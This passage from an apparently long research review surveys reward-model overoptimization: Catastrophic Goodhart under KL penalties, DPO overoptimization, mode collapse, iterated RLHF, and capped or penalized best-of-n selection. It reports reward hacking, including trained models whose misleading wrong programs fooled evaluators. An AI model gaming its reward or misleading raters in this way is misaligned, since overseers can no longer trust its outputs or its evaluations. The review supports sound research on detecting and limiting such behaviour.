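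Sampling can also do damage, but more slowly. With about 700,000 draws, best-of-n would return the bad sentence half the time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n fails this way when n is large, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that choosing the top-scoring response can make a reward model's flaws worse. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy had clearly fallen by 512 draws.

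### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version of the bad-sentence problem. Suppose the original model's scores have a finite average and a heavy tail, meaning one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Then for any target score, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target while staying within that KL divergence of the original model.

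The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and make scores above t more common, until they account for a share c/t of all outputs. This adds at least about c to the average score, because each of these outputs contributes more than t. The cost is roughly

KL ≈ (c/t) × log(1/original probability of a score above t)

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold t, so the penalty shrinks to zero as t rises. The table compares the penalty at c = 10 for a power law, in which the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

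| Threshold t | Share of outputs moved above t | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 500 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 500,000 nats |

In every row the average score rises by at least 10 points. Under the power law, achieving this rise through rarer and more extreme outputs takes less KL divergence, so a penalty on KL divergence steers the policy towards them. Under the bell curve, relying on such outputs would take a prohibitive amount of KL divergence.

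If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the original cannot have a noticeably higher average quality, so its score can grow without limit while users gain nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although in the theorem quality only returns to its starting level. The result holds even if error and quality are not independent. It applies to language models because each step of writing adds a token and the score depends only on the finished text.

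The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training unfolds. They think it more likely that score and KL divergence would grow together, in which case quality might improve too. In the last row of the table, the original model would produce a score above the threshold once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so an algorithm that learns from its own samples would need intermediate steps to get there. Kwa and colleagues consider failure more likely when developers adjust β to hold KL divergence at a fixed value, which is common practice. Training must then divide a fixed KL budget between better answers and more extreme errors, and when the errors have heavy tails, they raise the score far more per nat. This part of the argument rests on a toy model rather than a proof.

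If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the KL-penalized optimum grows without limit as β shrinks to zero. The results of filtering also depend largely on whether errors are light-tailed, so in the limit the shape of the error distribution matters more than the choice between filtering and training.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling-7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts by Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly like a bell curve, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens had heavy tails.

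Since random sampling rarely produces extreme scores, they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama would almost never generate it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats from Llama and would raise the average score by only about 0.02, far less than filtering can at the same divergence.

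The two reward models therefore showed no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, but this evidence is limited. Such a sample would probably miss a flaw rarer than one text in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

The measurements are puzzling because independent light-tailed errors should not make the gold score fall, yet it fell in 2022. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make the answer worse. That would fit extremal Goodhart. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

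### Training on preferences directly

Some training methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), use no separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the KL-penalized optimum and treats β × log(new probability/original probability) as the score of an answer. It trains the model to give the preferred answer in each human comparison the higher score. The model never writes new answers for a reward model to judge, so one might expect less opportunity for overoptimization.

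In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall anyway. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each method, then used GPT-4 to judge how often the summaries beat those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. When the penalty was weak, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

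The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well, and Gao and colleagues had used that form for best-of-n. The data therefore cannot show that each kind of optimizer has its own law.

Both the training method and the size of the model affected overoptimization. IPO was less prone to it than the other two methods, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and began to deteriorate almost at once. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, two policy sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The smaller models also relied more on length to predict what people prefer. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not prevent the deterioration.

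Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the cause may differ from that of ordinary reward hacking, and point to how little the comparisons constrain the model. Each comparison concerns only the relative probability of two answers, so a model can satisfy the comparisons while shifting probability to answers that nobody compared. Because their curves are based on GPT-4's judgements, the curves cannot show whether people would have noticed the decline.

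### When training misses its own optimum

In theory, sampling and ideal training become nearly the same for long answers. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves a formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum when n grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Writing k for 1/β, the divergence per token approaches

δ − k × s + log λ

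where δ is the logarithm of n per token, s is the reward per token that best-of-n reaches, and λ is the factor per token that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With the right k for a given δ, this comes to zero. The proof relies on unusually high average rewards becoming exponentially rarer as answers get longer, a pattern that a lone sentence with a score of 100,000 does not fit. The number of draws is also unrealistic. At a modest 0.1 nats per token, a 300-token answer needs the 10 trillion draws that LawrenceC mentioned.

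Real training may miss the optimum, as Christiano's reply to Marks implied it could. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with bigram models, which choose each symbol based only on the one before, and a reward that depended only on whether the output was valid. With such a reward and a small β, the optimum is close to filtering, because it keeps the valid outputs in their original proportions. A bigram model cannot represent that optimum exactly. With β = 0.02, training made 99.6% of outputs valid but left the models with almost no variety. Their KL divergence from the target was 5.86 nats, although another bigram model could have come within 0.95. The same collapse occurred with all eight random starting models.

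The direction in which the penalty measures KL divergence helps explain the collapse. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that the usual penalty discourages a model from writing what the original would rarely write, but not from abandoning what the original often wrote. A model could adopt a single style that made up 1% of the original's answers, drop everything else and incur a penalty of only 4.6 nats. In the paper's experiments, training with standard penalties narrowed the model to a few "shortcut" ways of answering and made it perform worse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward itself. A KL penalty counteracts that pressure without removing it, and only when carefully tuned.

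Outputs can lose variety without losing quality. In the bigram experiment, nearly every output was valid because the reward checked validity correctly. But if a rater overrates one style of answer, training can narrow the outputs in the same way until users see almost only that style, whereas best-of-64 sampling can make it at most 64 times as common.

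## Whether new ratings or a limit on optimization prevents the fall

Most experiments on overoptimization train a proxy once and then optimize a model against it increasingly hard. Developers can also collect new ratings on the partly trained model's outputs, or stop optimizing before quality falls. If either remedy works, the fall comes from pushing a fixed proxy too far, and careful developers can avoid it. Part of the fall will remain if people also misjudge the new outputs and nobody can tell when to stop.

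### An estimate for repeated feedback

Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning formula to k rounds of feedback. In each round, raters compare the current model's outputs, and the developers train a new reward model on those comparisons and optimize against it. The estimate assumes that α and β are the same in every round. It also assumes that distances add up, so that k equal rounds ending at a total distance d cover d/k each. One round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and all k rounds together gain

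d(α − β log d + β log k)

Splitting the same distance into k rounds therefore adds β·d·log k to the final gold score. The α term does not change, so new ratings do not reduce regressional Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues link to that term.

The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5. With a single round, the gain peaks at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats.

| Rounds | Gain at d = 2.72 | Distance at which the gain peaks | Gain at that peak |
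|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 5.4 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 10.9 | 5.44 |
| 8 | 4.19 | 21.7 | 10.9 |

For any fixed number of rounds, k, quality still falls eventually, but the amount of optimization at which it peaks grows in proportion to k. If developers kept adding short rounds, quality would never start to fall. On these assumptions, the fall comes entirely from optimizing against the same proxy for too long.

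The estimate can't hold for many rounds. If gold scores follow a bell curve, even a perfect proxy gains at most 1.41d, or 3.84 at d = 2.72, and the formula exceeds that limit from the seventh round. The formula greatly overstates the gain from very short rounds because its slope is infinite near d = 0. Gao and colleagues expect their law to break down below some minimum distance, but they did not measure that distance or test either assumption.

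### Four measured rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and they then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran nearly every set-up with eight random seeds.

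Overoptimization tended to shrink with each round, and gold scores rose. For most set-ups the improvement diminished after three rounds, and every design still showed a small amount of overoptimization after four.

These results support the direction of the 2022 estimate but not its details. Under the formula, equal rounds produce equal gains, but the measured gains shrank over successive rounds. The value of α may fall as the model improves, since a better model has less to gain. The larger policy in the 2022 experiment also gained less than the smaller one.

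The estimate also assumes that each round continues where the last one stopped. Wolf and colleagues found it more robust to restart from the original model each round and keep only the improved reward model. Policies that started from earlier trained versions often failed to recover from overoptimization in the first rounds. The formula does not describe the restart design, because distances do not accumulate across rounds.

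Part of the improvement may come from having more ratings rather than newer ones. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, and it gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first. In the 2022 experiment, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, so a first round with 1,000 instructions may have produced an unusually weak proxy.

### What new ratings leave in place

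New ratings bring the reward model's scores closer to human approval on the outputs the model now writes, but they don't narrow the gap between approval and quality. If raters dislike 600-word answers full of padding, a few hundred comparisons of such answers will correct a reward model that learned to favour length. If they like the padding, the same comparisons will train the reward model to keep favouring length.

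Wolf and colleagues' experiment cannot detect this problem, because the gold model both supplied the ratings in every round and defined quality. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment suggests how serious the problem could be. After the model was trained, evaluators accepted almost half of its wrong programs on problems it had also failed before training. If the researchers had used those verdicts as new training data, they would have labeled all the accepted programs as correct, and a second round of training would have rewarded the misleading style more reliably than the first.

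The objection is much weaker when people reject the over-optimized outputs. Labellers disliked the garbled Reddit summaries that an early reward model scored highly, so training the model on new comparisons would have lowered those scores.

Raters might also improve with aids such as the white lines in the robot hand's scene, or with training like that of the summarization labellers, but neither project compared raters with and without this help as optimization grew stronger. Gao and colleagues also mention recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other systems' outputs, as an approach to rater error that has some theoretical limitations. One risk is that a helper trained on human approval may also learn to sound convincing.

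Partial help may only delay the failure. In the earlier example, where one draft in a hundred cites an invented source, best-of-100 sampling delivers a false citation 63% of the time. If a checking tool catches nine in ten of these citations, only one draft in a thousand deceives the rater, and the figure drops to about 10%. It returns to 63% at a thousand draws, so the tool delays the failure by a factor of ten in n, or 2.3 nats.

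### Caps chosen with known answers

The other remedy is to limit optimization. Gui and colleagues tested a cap on the number of draws for each of their 65 pairings of a task with a reward model. They split each pairing's prompts in half. On one half, they checked whether the four highest-scoring answers were less accurate on average than all 32. If so, they capped the number of draws at whichever number gave the best accuracy on that half. Otherwise, they left it at 32. They then measured the result on the other half and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

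The caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.0085 compared with using best-of-32 everywhere, or a little under one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.0019 to 0.0168). On the six pairings with a bad top tail, the gain was 0.0924. Averaged over all 65 pairings, those six gains alone come to 0.0085, so the other 59 pairings contributed practically nothing. A softer method, which picks an answer at random but favours higher ranks, did about as well, gaining 0.0068 overall and 0.0916 on the six.

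For three of the six, accuracy fell as soon as there was a second draw, so the best cap is a single draw, which amounts to not using the reward model. Setting a cap this way is sensible and does little harm where the proxy is sound. But it requires the highest-scoring answers to be marked right or wrong. If people had marked them by approving or rejecting answers they could not judge, the cap would have protected their approval rather than accuracy. In the answer-length example, approval rises with every draw, so a cap based on approval would never take effect.

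HedgeTune, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looks for the setting at which true reward is highest, both for best-of-n and for related methods whose strength operators can adjust more finely. One of these, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of answers and closely approximates the KL-penalized optimum when rewards follow a uniform distribution. The paper reports clear improvements over standard best-of-n with little extra computation. But HedgeTune tunes its parameters on validation data for each dataset, as Yano and colleagues point out, so it too requires someone to know the true reward of the answers in that data.

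### Stopping without known answers

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that uses only the scores. After each new answer, the rule fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores collected for that prompt. It treats the curve with the higher average as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones. If the curve for wrong answers is wider, a wrong answer should eventually get the top score, and the rule uses the fitted averages and spreads to calculate n*, the number of draws at which wrong answers overtake correct ones. Sampling stops once the number of draws reaches n*, but never before 32 draws. The operator then returns the best-scoring answer.

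The researchers tested the rule on a reward model whose selections often became less accurate as n grew. On the data where accuracy fell, the rule beat standard best-of-n with far fewer draws. It didn't improve on best-of-n where accuracy kept rising, and in principle stopping early can only reduce accuracy there.

Even when its assumptions hold, the rule may stop late, because accuracy can peak long before n*. In the earlier example, accuracy peaked near 15 draws, while n* was 259. The minimum of 32 draws also prevents the rule from stopping at a very early peak, such as the one at two draws for Eurus-RM-7B.

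The rule needs no labels, but it depends on correct answers scoring higher on average. They did in most of the mathematics and programming data, and this is least likely to hold for answers that people misjudge. If wrong answers score higher on average, the rule treats them as the correct ones. It then stops sampling if the correct answers' scores are more spread out, even though more draws would eventually have helped. Sampling continues while accuracy falls if the wrong answers' scores are more spread out. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that such cases and open-ended tasks need further study.

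### Penalties for unfamiliar outputs

Yu and colleagues change the score instead of the number of draws, with the unfamiliarity penalty described earlier:

adjusted score = reward score − weight × prediction error

The prediction error comes from their small network, which trains on the language model's own answers to a set of prompts, so nobody has to label which answers are right. The researchers also tried selecting by the penalty alone, returning the most typical of the 512 answers regardless of its reward model score.

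| Accuracy at n = 512 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Compared with selecting answers by typicality alone, adding the reward model's score improved results on school mathematics by less than a point and worsened them on the two harder sets. The penalty therefore protects accuracy largely by bringing the selection back to typical answers.

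The penalty lowers the rank of unusual answers, whether or not they are wrong. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a problem about laundry first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The researchers think the answer registered as unusual because it ignored the requested format. The penalty would also lower the rank of a brilliant answer in an unusual form, just as a rule against unfamiliar methods in the surgery example excludes both the acid and the laser.

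The penalty also does not remove a fault that is already common in ordinary answers, such as agreeing with the user. Choosing its weight can require questions with known answers. Accuracy on GSM8K at 512 draws was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8, and Yu and colleagues expect the best weight to vary between tasks and reward models.

### Limits that rely on ordinary outputs

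Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, first establish how much any selection rule can achieve. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the original model's outputs. Let C measure how far a better policy departs from the original, as the average factor by which it raises the probability of the answers it writes. In the worst case, every rule falls short of that policy by at least

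¼ × √(C × ε²)

A policy that picks at random from the best 1% of outputs has C = 100. With ε = 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall can be 0.25, because an average hides concentrated errors. A reward model that is wrong by a full point on 1% of outputs and exactly right on the rest has an average squared error of only 0.01, and no one can tell from the scores which outputs it gets wrong.

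Their own rule therefore penalizes C. Let w be the factor by which selection multiplies an output's original probability. The rule maximizes the average score minus β/2 times the average of w² over the original model's outputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (score − c)/β, or zero for scores below c

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Under a KL penalty, w grows exponentially with the score, but here it grows only in a straight line. The difference is large in the earlier example of one overrated sentence among a million ordinary ones.

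| Rule (illustrative) | Share of outputs that are the bad sentence | Average score of the ordinary outputs |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 10,000 | 2.1% | 50.1 |
| Penalty on C, β = 12.6 | 0.8% | 83.3 |
| Penalty on C, β = 2.1 | 4.8% | 93.3 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 0.01% | 99.5 |

Huang and colleagues apply the rule by drawing answers and accepting each one with a probability that depends on w. They prove that quality does not deteriorate as the number of draws grows, because extra draws only bring the result closer to one fixed distribution. In their tests on GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n but did not fall under their rule.

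Huang and colleagues' rule gives up some of the improvement that best-of-n offers at its best setting. They report several cases where the rule reached a higher peak, but Yu and colleagues call it too conservative, and Sriraman and Block observe that well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better or needed fewer draws. Adam Block co-wrote all three papers, so the criticism comes partly from someone who helped propose the rule.

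The last row of the table is a simpler rule that Sriraman and Block propose, with M = 100. The operator draws N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M. With M = 15 and 1,500 draws, that means any of the best hundred. No output becomes more than about M times as likely as before, however large N is. If the proxy misranks a share ε of ordinary pairs, its error rate on the selected outputs can therefore be at most M × ε. For large N, their proof implies that the selected answer beats a random one in true quality with a probability of at least

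1 − 1/(2M) − M × ε

In the answer-length example, ε is 0.23%. The guarantee is strongest near M = 15, where it is about 93%. It drops to 76.5% at M = 100, and beyond about M = 430 there is no guarantee. The guarantee for best-of-n likewise strengthens with the first draws and weakens once n passes its best value. Sriraman and Block also prove that no selection rule can do much better by this measure, and that best-of-n with the right n comes close.

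This approach has an advantage over the caps and HedgeTune because it needs the error rate only on ordinary outputs, where people have the best chance of judging correctly. That rate is still hard to measure. The errors must be about quality, so the checkers need enough time or expertise to find what ordinary raters miss. At a rate of 0.23%, a thousand pairs would contain only about two such errors.

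The rule also gives up the very best answers. With M = 15, the selected answer is on average at about the 97th percentile of proxy scores, no matter how many draws the operator makes. Another limitation is that a win rate measures how often an answer is worse, not how much worse it is. Sriraman and Block defend the measure because people usually supply comparisons, not numerical rewards. That seems reasonable for film recommendations, but for drug dosages, the 7% of comparisons an answer loses could matter more than the 93% it wins.

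Each of these guarantees is relative to the model that produces the draws. If developers train the model to imitate the selected answers and then select again, the factors multiply, so two rounds with M = 15 can make an output 225 times as likely as it was originally. Developers must measure ε again on the new model's ordinary output for the second round to start with a valid guarantee. In the programming experiment, misleading programs had become common in the trained model's ordinary output, and the students who judged them were wrong 45.7% of the time.
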